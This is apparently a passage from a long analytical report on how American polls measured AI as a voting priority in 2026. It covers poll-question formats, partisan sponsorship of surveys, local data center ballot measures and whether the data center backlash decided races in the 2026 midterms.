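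Downs expected institutions to outlive public interest, so this history does not completely refute him. According to Power Line, he also expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most. Some people use his theory to argue that a backlash will come to nothing once the public is bored, and the history counts more against their argument than against his.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether government activity falls back to its old level after a peak. The study recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the five policy areas it could compare, activity was 66% higher on average after the busiest decade than before it.

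That average is less reliable than it looks. One of the five areas was defense, where the Cold War created new reasons for activity after the 1940s peak. Another was transportation, which peaked in the 1960s. Their figures for the "1970s" run to mid-1982, and after allowing for the extra years, transportation had fewer changes a year after its peak than before it. They could not make the comparison for the environment, because its busiest decade was the last in their data.

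They also found that in eleven of twelve policy areas, federal activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or, as with the environment, in the following one. Legislators could therefore be busiest with AI after most voters have started to lose interest in it.

Media attention to the environment later recovered and fell again. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and columnist, wrote in 1995 that she had watched it go through "two full turns". By then voters rarely treated the environment as a national priority. Ladd and Bowman reported in Resources in June 1996 that it had ranked fourteenth of fifteen problems in a survey that January. They called the environment a "settled" issue because large majorities agreed on the goal and had turned their attention to other things.

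The environment still mattered in local and state politics, but it did not always help the same party. In a special Senate election in Oregon in 1996, 12% of voters called it their most important issue, and 72% of those voters chose the Democrat, who won. But in 1994, majorities of voters in eight of nine western states said the Clinton administration's land use and environmental policies had hurt their state, and those voters decisively favoured Republicans. If AI follows this pattern, data centers could still decide some local elections after they are no longer a national issue, and voters in towns that depend on data center jobs might vote against candidates who oppose them.

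A settled issue can also return to national politics. In the early 1980s, many Americans came to believe that two of President Reagan's appointees, James Watt and Anne Gorsuch Burford, did not share their commitment to the environment. Ladd and Bowman say this made the issue intense again. Congress could similarly revive AI as an issue by adopting the White House's March 2026 plan to override state regulation, even if most voters had stopped thinking about AI by then.

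## How polls measure priorities, and where AI ranks

In 2026, the share of Americans who called AI a priority was either below 1% or above a third, depending on how pollsters asked. Gallup got the low figure by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, got the high one by asking whether AI was among the issues that mattered most to people's votes. The same difference in format produced a similar gap for pollution in the 1970s.

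The polls that follow are American unless stated otherwise, and pollsters conducted all of them before the election of 3 November.

### Naming a problem without a list

Every month, Gallup (2026) asks adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. The closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Between January and July 2026, it reached 1% in April and stayed below 0.5% in the other six months. In July's sample of about 1,200 adults, below 0.5% is fewer than six people, and some of them may have been thinking of phones or social media. In the same month, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

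This format has the advantage of not mentioning AI, so anyone who names AI was already thinking about it. But we learn little from it about people's third or tenth concern. Although Gallup accepts more than one answer, July's answers add up to only 133%, so most people apparently gave just one.

The answers also follow events closely. The share naming immigration fell from 20% in February to 8% in May, while the share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% to 8% between February and April. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that the word "problem" is partly responsible, because it mixes how important an issue is to people with how badly they think things are going. The economy always matters to voters, but they are much less likely to call it a problem when prices are stable and jobs are plentiful.

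Multiplying importance by how bad things are gives a rough picture of the effect. Suppose Denise, the hospital receptionist, gives prices 9 out of 10 for importance and AI 5. In a year of stable prices, she rates how bad things are at 2 for prices and 6 for AI. AI scores 30 and prices score 18, so she names AI. The next year inflation returns, and she rates prices at 8. Prices now score 72 and AI still scores 30, so she names prices, although she cares about AI as much as before and thinks it is going just as badly. Similarly, a rise in Gallup's figure for AI could mean that inflation had eased.

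Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, compared the two wordings in Britain and found strikingly similar answers. Answers about issues also mostly followed how bad things were.

*Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) suggests that some voters in the 2005 British election took "most important issue" to mean the one that mattered most to them, while others took it to mean the one at the top of the national agenda. People often named issues that were prominent in the campaign without knowing much about them. This should raise the share of people who name a heavily covered subject such as AI, so its tiny share in Gallup's polls is stronger evidence that it is a low priority.

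Unprompted answers are also hard to sort. Since 2023, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have asked 10,492 Americans to name the single most important problem. According to WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, the most common term, "inflation", came from only 6.1% to 7.5% of them. Pollsters get larger numbers by grouping answers, and the grouping can decide which issue comes first. In February 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) used an AI tool to sort the answers of 2,000 registered voters. The economy led with 23%, followed by immigration with 20%, but the tool had put ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, in a separate category with 8%. Combining the two categories would have put immigration first, assuming the tool counted nobody twice.

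Other unprompted questions have not found much more concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports what registered voters most wanted their local congressional candidates to talk about. This question avoids the word "problem" and is more directly useful to a campaign. In July, 29% gave an economic answer, and AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% of voters.

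AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll of 1,146 adults, let people list up to five priorities for the government. Immigration was on 44% of the lists and health care was on 41%. AP-NORC's summary of the results does not mention AI.

### Choosing from a list

A list reminds people of concerns they might not think of on the phone. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters saw 16 issues in random order and chose the biggest and second biggest facing the country. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%. A month later, both figures were 2%, according to Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

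In both months AI's combined share was 4%, which tied it for tenth place among 16 issues. The cost of living had 46% in June and 45% in July. If voters had spread their two choices evenly, each issue would have received about 12%.

The number of issues respondents can pick also affects the results. In the poll by The Argument, an online magazine, 6% of registered voters put AI in their top two issues. That is several times the share who made it their first choice in Echelon's polls, but close to Echelon's combined figure. The remaining difference may come from the issue lists, the samples or chance.

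Respondents can choose only from the pollster's list of issues, and the pollster decides how to divide them up. On Echelon's list, someone who expects AI to take their job has to choose between "artificial intelligence" and "jobs and the economy". If the list split AI into data centers, chatbots and automation, each would probably get an even smaller share than AI does as a single issue.

Changes in polling method can also look like changes in opinion. YouGov asks, "Which of these is the most important issue for you?" Since June 2025 it has shown people all the issues at once. Before that, people rated each issue and then chose among the ones they had rated equally important. A rise or fall in an issue's share between spring and autumn 2025 could therefore come from the new method.

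### Rating issues one at a time

Pollsters can instead ask how important each issue on a list is, and AI gets its highest scores this way. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports AP-NORC's survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. In it, 35% put AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These shares add up to 337%, so respondents gave this answer for more than three of the five issues on average.

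EconoTimes also reports that in Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% said data center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47% said the same of Iran. In its 2018 midterm polling, Gallup offered four answers, from "extremely important" down to "not that important". If Gallup used the same scale in 2026, some of the other 70% called data centers very important. The economy, health care and the Iran war led the list, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

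Ratings can show concern about an issue even when it isn't anyone's top priority. They separate people who care about AI from people who don't, even if both groups care more about prices. The disadvantage is that respondents can call every issue important. In April 2026, Pew asked 5,103 adults about 13 national problems for *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026). The shares who called each one "a very big problem" add up to 679%, so the average adult thought the country had almost seven very big problems. AI was not one of the 13, so these ratings don't show how concerned people were about it.

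People who call an issue important may not give it extra weight when they vote. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels used American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 and found that voters' views on the issues they rated highly had no more effect on their choice of candidate than their views on other issues. The surveys are old, but the result is a good reason not to read AP-NORC's 35% as the share of people who would base their vote on AI.

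### Forcing people to trade issues off

A trade-off question makes people choose between issues repeatedly. In the version called maxdiff, short for maximum difference, they typically see a few issues at a time and pick the most and the least important. They then do the same with other combinations. A simple score for each issue is:

score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

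Suppose a pollster shows AI 1,000 times, and people choose it as most important 150 times and least important 350 times. Its score is −0.20. If the counts a year later are 220 and 280, the score is −0.06. AI has risen a lot but is still below the average for all issues, which is zero. The score can rise this much even if nobody in the survey considers AI the country's main problem, because it also rises when people move AI from thirtieth to fifteenth place on their own lists.

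The Democratic firm Blue Rose Research used this method to rank AI among other issues. The method handles long lists well and prevents people from calling everything important. But a maxdiff score only compares issues with each other, so it cannot show whether people care deeply about all of them or hardly care about any.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck produced with the climate coalition America Is All In, lists higher utility costs as the top worry about data centers, at 64%. Respondents saw random pairs of worries and chose utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included it, whereas they would choose an average worry half the time. The figure is easy to misread as the share of people who considered utility costs their main worry.

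### The 2026 figures side by side

The table puts the unprompted questions first, then the lists, ratings and trade-offs.

| Pollster or source | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | January to July, monthly | About 1,200 adults in July | Most important problem facing the country, no list | 1% in April, under 0.5% in other months (computers and technology) |
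| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July | Registered voters | The one issue they most want local candidates for Congress to discuss, no list | Not among answers reaching 4% |
| Echelon Insights | 11–14 June | 1,012 likely voters | Biggest and second biggest issue, from a list of 16 | 1% first, 4% in top two |
| Echelon Insights, from Puck | July | Voters | Same as in June | 2% first, 4% in top two |
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Top two issues | 6% |
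| AP-NORC, from EconoTimes | 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Whether each issue is among the most important for their vote | 35% (economy 85%) |
| Gallup, from EconoTimes | 1–19 October | Registered voters | How important each issue is to their vote for Congress | 30% "extremely important" (data center construction) |
| Gracia and Shepard for Pew | 20–26 April | 5,103 adults | How big a problem each of 13 issues is | Not on the list |
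| Blue Rose Research | March | Not stated for the ranking | Most important issue facing America, by maxdiff | 30th of 40 |

### Why the figures do not contradict one another

The same voters could have produced nearly all of these results without changing their minds. Imagine 100 of them answering one question after another:

1. A pollster asks about each issue separately. As in AP-NORC's survey, 35 people put AI among the most important. They don't have to give anything up to do so, and most say the same about the economy and the cost of living.
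2. The pollster allows only two issues each, so the group has 200 choices to make. In Echelon's June poll, the cost of living, political corruption, jobs and the economy, and the state of democracy took about 120 of the 200. AI gets between four and six. About 30 people who called it important a moment ago still think so, but each has two bigger concerns.
3. The pollster allows only one issue. AI is the first choice of one or two people.
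4. The pollster takes the list away. One of those people says "the economy" or "the government" because that comes to mind first, and perhaps nobody mentions AI.

Denise would be one of the 35 in the first step and would disappear in the second, when she chose prices and health care.

The real polls were months apart, so some of the difference between 6% in early June and 35% in October may be genuine growth, especially as opposition to local data centers was rising during that period. But the format also makes a large difference for issues that were already familiar. In October, 85% called the economy one of the most important issues for their vote, while in July only 28% named any economic problem in answer to Gallup's unprompted question. The rating format's figure was about three times as high for the economy and at least 70 times as high for AI. Separate ratings therefore raise the figures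 for minor issues the most proportionally, because nearly everyone already cares about the major ones.

Other polling in October suggests that the 30% who called data centers extremely important had other priorities. NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026) reports on a survey of registered voters in five battleground states, including Iowa, which found that data centers were not a major priority in deciding their vote.

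The best measure depends on what it is used for. In a general election, AI competes with every other issue, so questions that allow only one or two choices are the better guide. For a county's vote on a single data center, ratings and plain opinion questions are more useful. Trade-off scores are useful for forecasting because they can move long before anyone names AI in a Gallup poll.

### Level and trend

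Blue Rose Research's deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues and reported that it had risen the most over the past year. People who think the backlash is overblown and people who think it is the future of American politics can each cite part of this finding. But an issue can rank low and still be rising fast, as the maxdiff example shows. A minor issue also has more room to rise than the cost of living, which is already at or near the top.

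AI dropped slightly to 30th of 40 in the March deck, but ten issues were below it in both rankings. Blue Rose may have added an issue that people considered more important, so the drop is not a sign of decline.

Comparisons of rank can also sound more dramatic than they are. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* noted that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. In Echelon's June poll, 4% chose AI, ahead of gun rights and abortion (2% each) but behind the environment and climate change (6%), and all four were near the bottom. However, the comparison with guns is also a reason not to dismiss AI because of its low rank. Very few voters choose gun rights from a list of 16, yet the issue public for guns has shaped American elections for decades.

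There is less evidence that AI is rising as a priority than that it ranks low. Blue Rose's ranking is the main source for the rise, and Gallup's figures are too small to confirm or refute it. The share of Americans naming AI could quadruple from 0.1% to 0.4% without changing Gallup's published tables. Echelon's combined figure did not change between June and July, though one month is too short to show a trend. Convincing evidence of a trend would require polls that use the same question, the same list of issues and the same kind of sample for at least a year.

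Even a well-measured rise may not continue. Some of it could come from people hearing about AI as a political issue for the first time, which can happen only once per person. In the March deck, 23% of Americans had heard nothing about data center construction in the country, and 43% had heard nothing about any in their own community. Those people might become concerned if they hear about a project in their county, or they might not care.

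### Concern about AI under other headings

Some people who worry about AI may tell a pollster that they worry about jobs or prices. Blue Rose's surveys suggest that many people connect AI with these issues. Americans who expected AI to be bad for the number of jobs in the country outnumbered those who expected it to be good by 49 percentage points. The gap was 20 points for electricity bills and 17 for the cost of living.

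In Gallup's unprompted question, though, answers about jobs can't include much concern about AI, because few people give them. The share naming unemployment or jobs was never above 3% between January and July, and was 1% in July. Even if all of those people had been thinking of AI, it would still have been a minor issue. Answers about prices could include more concern about AI. If one in ten of the people who named the cost of living in July had meant electricity bills and blamed data centers for them, that would add about one point. Together, these generous assumptions would bring AI to between 2% and 3%.

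Closed lists could hide more concern about AI, because their categories are broader. In Echelon's June poll, 23% of likely voters chose "Jobs and the economy" as one of their top two issues. If a fifth of them were mainly worried about automation, counting them under AI would more than double AI's share. The published answers don't show what the real proportion is.

Changes in related worries are also ambiguous. Gracia and Shepard report that the share of adults calling unemployment a very big problem rose by 11 points to 36% between February 2025 and April 2026. Democrats' unhappiness with the economy under a Republican president probably explains more of this rise than fear of AI does. The share rose from 27% to 47% among Democrats and only from 21% to 25% among Republicans, although Blue Rose found that Trump voters were nearly as pessimistic as Harris voters about what AI would do to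 jobs.

Pollsters could measure how much concern about AI and data centers falls under broader categories by asking a follow-up question. In July, Echelon asked people who had chosen political corruption what kind they were thinking of, and let them answer in their own words. A pollster could do the same for people who chose jobs or the cost of living, and count how many mention AI or data centers without prompting.

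### Polls with a purpose

Much of the polling on AI comes from organisations with a stake in the result. Blue Rose works for Democrats, and the last slide of its affordability deck compares how well different video messages increase support for them. ITIF, a technology think tank, attacked the deck in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), partly over a question about the government's priorities for AI. People had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. They chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF calls this a false choice, and it is right that the result shows little about which AI policies people want.

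ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of emphasising the most alarming numbers. It points out that Americans were almost evenly split on AI's future development, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. But ITIF, like Blue Rose, chose the numbers that suited it. It leaves out another question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 39% were pessimistic and only 18% optimistic.

The March deck contains a plainer error. Blue Rose asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, and 69% said it would be mostly harmful. Blue Rose dropped that condition in the deck's conclusions, writing that nearly seven in ten believed "AI's rise" would be mostly harmful. Anyone who read only the conclusions would mistake views on a hypothetical superhuman AI for views on AI in general.

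These faults do little to weaken the ranking of issues. The wording is neutral, and putting AI in 29th place would hardly help a firm exaggerate its importance. Echelon Insights, founded by Republican pollsters, also found AI in the lower half of its list. The claim that AI was rising fastest deserves more caution, because it suited Blue Rose's argument and has less support from other pollsters.

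The order of a poll's questions can affect its results as much as who paid for it. Echelon's June survey asked about a local AI data center both before and after people judged six critical statements about data centers and six arguments in their favour. Opposition fell from 62% to 58%. Echelon had asked for the country's biggest issue near the start, before any of this material. If it had asked afterwards, more people would probably have chosen AI, because they had just spent several minutes thinking about it.

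### Comparisons with Britain and the European Union

Regular surveys in Britain and the European Union also ask about the most important issues, but their results are not directly comparable with Gallup's. The pollster Ipsos asks Britons to name the most important issue, without giving them a list, and then to name other important ones. It usually publishes the share who name an issue in either answer, which should be higher for a minor issue than Gallup's figure. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey, lets people choose up to two issues from a list, so Echelon's combined figure is a closer American match than Gallup's.

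If 3% of Britons named AI to Ipsos while under 0.5% of Americans named it to Gallup, the extra answers could account for much of the difference. Research by Johns and by Jennings and Wlezien suggests that British answers also reflect a mix of personal concern, the news and how badly things are going. A fair comparison would require asking both publics the same question in the same month. The petition experiment did use the same design in the United States, Germany and Italy, with similar results.

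### Why people who fear AI do not put it first

Many more people are afraid of AI than treat it as a priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) did not put AI among their top two issues.

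After allowing for rounding in these figures, people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and prioritised AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% or 6% prioritised AI.

Many of them may not have held the belief firmly. Someone who has never considered the question may say "likely" because they have seen films about it or because the pollster brought it up. There is a hint of this in Blue Rose's March survey of 6,594 people, in which 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year. When the question specified losing a job because of AI, 56% were concerned. AI is only one of many reasons for losing a job, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Mentioning AI seems to have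 produced some of the worry.

Others may hold the belief sincerely but see the danger as remote. In the same survey, 79% were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer jobs, far more than were concerned about their own families. Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

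Voters may also doubt that their vote would make a difference. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

If Jain and Yank-Jacobs are right, a crisis could close the gap quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. He also says that anyone who claims to know AI's political implications "is lying, honestly".

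The comparison also shows that priorities can fall again. In December 2024, two and a half years after the Court's decision, 16% of Americans still listed abortion or women's rights among their priorities for the government, according to AP-NORC. A year later only 4% did, although the Court had not restored the right. Abortion had been a prominent subject in the 2024 presidential campaign, which by then had been over for a year. If a disaster made AI a top concern in 2027, AI could remain one through the 2028 election and then drop down the list by the end of 2029.

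## How concern about AI affected the 2026 midterms

Most Americans still gave AI a low priority when they voted on 3 November 2026. But ballots in dozens of towns and counties included a question about data centers, and the side that wanted to limit them won almost everywhere. Few of those voters would have named AI as the country's main problem, but many felt a general unease about it, which they could express by voting against a data center proposed nearby.

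It is much harder to tell whether concern about AI also decided who won governorships and seats in Congress, because prices and President Trump dominated those races.

### How data centers gave voters a target

Lundry (2026), a polling consultant, argues in *Data Center Doldrums* that data centers lost so heavily in an election about the cost of living because people can't vote against the price of groceries but can vote against a 200-acre building site that they expect to raise their electricity bill. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. In a national survey by the pollster TrueDot in late October, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid, at 15% each.

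Voters were also angry about how officials had made the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. The city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents petitioned for a public vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn all four rezonings in November. They may have wanted to keep other developers out, or to rebuke the council.

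In Texas, part of the argument was about public money, and people could object to tax breaks for data centers without having any opinion of AI. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which researchers expect to cost about $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a community organiser in El Paso said rural voters had connected the exemption with school closures.

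### How opinion changed during 2026

Opposition to data centers grew quickly. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that in October half of Americans opposed having one within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Annenberg's surveys found that opposition rose 12 points between winter and summer. Among POLITICO's respondents, supporting data center construction slightly helped a candidate in January but hurt one by October.

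Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that attitudes toward data centers had become more negative and more partisan over six months. In an October CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 80% of Democrats opposed a data center nearby and 4% supported one, while 24% of Republicans and people who leaned Republican supported one. Still, most voters in both parties were opposed by election day. In the CBS exit poll, according to Lundry, 62% of Republicans did not want a data center in their own community, and nor did 78% of independents or 87% of Democrats.

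People object much more to a data center near them than to data centers in general. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers across the country, but 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least a quarter of these voters therefore opposed a data center in their town without opposing data centers nationally. A politician who read only the local figure would badly overestimate support for a national ban.

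Polls on local data centers also differ. In a Gallup survey reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), seven in ten Americans were opposed, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Location | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | January | Within three miles of home | 28% |
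| Gallup, from Jones | Published in May | Local area | About 70% |
| POLITICO | October | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| CNBC, from Political Wire | October | Nearby | 63% |
| CBS exit poll, from Lundry | 3 November | The voter's community | 76% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published in November | Local area | 57% |

POLITICO's poll series shows opposition nearly doubling over the year, but comparing Gallup's figure with Rasmussen's would suggest that it fell between May and November. Comparisons across pollsters can mislead because pollsters differ in whom they ask and in how easily they let people take neither side, as about a quarter of voters did in the CNBC poll.

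### The local ballot contests

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted 41 local votes on data centers on 3 November. Voters favored limiting development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding.

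The one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota. The proposed rule would have required an outside review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. About three quarters of the 430 voters rejected it, according to Lundry.

Other counts differ because deciding what qualifies as a vote on data centers takes some judgement. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker that Lundry built, includes requirements for voter approval if their purpose is to stop a data center. Lundry counted 47 contests that day, and the restrictive side won 46. Part of the difference is in Maine, where Lundry counted seven moratoriums and Bonatesta three. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) also gives the figures 47 and 46, but for a different set of votes, Ballotpedia's 41 contests plus six from earlier in the year.

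#### How places came to vote

Most of these votes took place where opponents had already organised, so the towns and counties that held them were not a random sample of the country. Residents had used petitions to put 31 of the 38 local measures on the year's calendar in September on the ballot, and local governments had referred the other seven, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026).

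Some organised opponents of data centres failed to get a public vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes three such attempts from the spring. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the law did not allow a referendum on tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners wanted to overturn before it could go to a vote.

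This selection probably explains why the votes happened better than why opponents won them. Across Lundry's 47 contests, the restrictive side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, close to the 76% of voters nationally who told exit pollsters they opposed a data center in their community. The comparison is loose, because survey respondents give up nothing by opposing a data center, whereas a town that bans one may lose tax revenue. But it gives no sign that these places were unusually hostile to data centers.

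The contests were also on the same ballot as the midterms, so they drew people who had come to vote for other reasons. Opponents could not have won just because everyone else stayed at home. Towns in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota scheduled four more votes for December, without a general election to bring out less interested voters.

#### How the wording affected the margin

The more directly a question concerned a data center, the better the restrictive side did. Lundry's averages for each type of measure were:

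- advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers: 81%
- votes on a specific project: 79%
- bans on data centers of any size: 78%
- moratoriums: 74%
- bans above a certain size or power use: 71%
- general rules on planning or large developments: 51%, or 57% without Harwood

The side favoring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a proposed data center only by adopting zoning for the whole township. The zoning measure passed with 53% of 627 votes. Some voters may have opposed the data center but disliked zoning more.

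Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which could have helped data center opponents when a no vote meant stopping a project. But this tendency can't explain most of their 40 victories, because 27 of them required a majority to vote yes. In Harwood, it may have hurt the opponents.

### Why the exit polls and Cygnal gave such different answers

AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But four days after CBS published that result, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", according to Mills.

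NBC and Cygnal asked different questions. NBC's exit poll asked voters how much of a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress, and 23% said "crucial" and 33% "major", or 56% in total. Cygnal's question, as Buchanan described it, asked what drove people's vote and offered AI as one of several options, so people who chose AI had to put it ahead of prices and every other option. CBS and NBC have usually shared an exit poll, and both reported that 76% opposed a data center in their community, so their results should not count as two separate findings.

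Voters in the exit poll rated each issue separately rather than choosing among them. AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56%, well below government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). The AP Voter Poll, which according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, found a similar share for the highest rating, with about one in four voters calling AI data centers crucial.

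TrueDot tested the effect of question wording in its October survey. The firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two groups. It asked one group to what extent their vote depended on where candidates stood on data centers, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". It asked the other group whether this affected their vote at all, then asked those who said yes how much. Only 33% of the second group said yes. Many people will apparently say that an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did.

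If the exit poll's wording inflated its result by the same proportion, correcting for it would lower the 56% to about 32%. This is only a rough estimate because the surveys offered different answer options and used different samples.

OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and had an interest in showing that few voters cared about data centers. The survey found that 3% of respondents called data centers the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. But in an October NBC poll, 3% also named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. A sponsor would also find it hard to bias a comparison between two question wordings assigned at random.

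Denise, the hospital receptionist in Ohio, could have contributed to both results. If she voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown for the Senate because of prices, after seeing his advertisements about data centers, she might truthfully tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor and tell Cygnal that the cost of living drove her vote. The exit poll shows how many voters considered data centers a major factor, and Cygnal's poll shows how few put AI first. Neither shows whether Denise would have voted for Brown's opponent if nobody had mentioned data centers.

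### Races that supposedly turned on data centers

Several commentaries, including Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), credited the backlash with Democratic victories. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) linked Democrats' hard line against data centers to their wins in the governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centers where Republicans had long held the office. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a halt to new data centers until the legislature could restrict them.

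Ohio's Senate race is among those that data centers are most likely to have decided. Brown called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and made them central to his campaign, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before the election, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

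Brown beat Husted by about five points. In a group of 100 voters, each person who switches between them changes the margin by two points, so data centers would have decided the race if they moved about 2.5 of every 100 voters from Husted to Brown.

If 1% of Ohio voters put data centers first, as in Cygnal's poll, and all of them would otherwise have chosen Husted, the issue would have added only two points to Brown's margin. At 3%, the figure in the NBC and TrueDot polls, it would have added six points, enough to decide the race. But many of these voters were probably Democrats already. If half were, the issue would have added three points, and Brown would have won without it.

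This estimate could be too low. The percentages are national, and concern may be higher in Ohio, which has more than 200 data centers and held 21 of the local votes. Some voters may also have changed sides because of data centers without considering them the main issue.

Extra turnout from the local contests almost certainly did not decide the race. About four million people voted in Ohio's 2022 midterm, so a five-point margin is around 200,000 votes. All 47 local contests, across ten states, drew only about 260,000 voters, most of whom would have voted anyway.

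Democrats also did well almost everywhere, so a local explanation is less necessary. Bonatesta reports that by the afternoon of 5 November, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and Republicans had made no net gains in any chamber. Governors' positions on data centers do not seem to have changed the pattern. Abbott, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

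CBS found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but this does not show that their opposition caused their vote. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, and most Republicans opposed having one in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. This does not show that the issue affected votes either, because voters can prefer one party on an issue that has no effect on their vote.

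### Campaign money from the AI industry

Leading the Future, the best-known network of pro-industry political committees, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The network supported candidates of both parties but, like other pro-industry groups, struggled to win races despite its funding.

The network's record is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI. A network can win nearly every race by backing safe incumbents or lose most by backing underdogs, so its win rate doesn't show whether its money helped. The network's advertisements largely avoided AI, so many voters who rejected its candidates would not have known that AI companies had an interest in the race.

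The comparison with Public First, the rival network, has the same problem. Together the two networks spent an average of a little over $1 million on each race they entered. To measure the effect of this spending, researchers would need to compare candidates who received the money with similar candidates who did not. They would also need to track how the winners vote on AI legislation, because a donor whose candidates lose can still make the winners reluctant to oppose it.

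### What would show that AI changed a result

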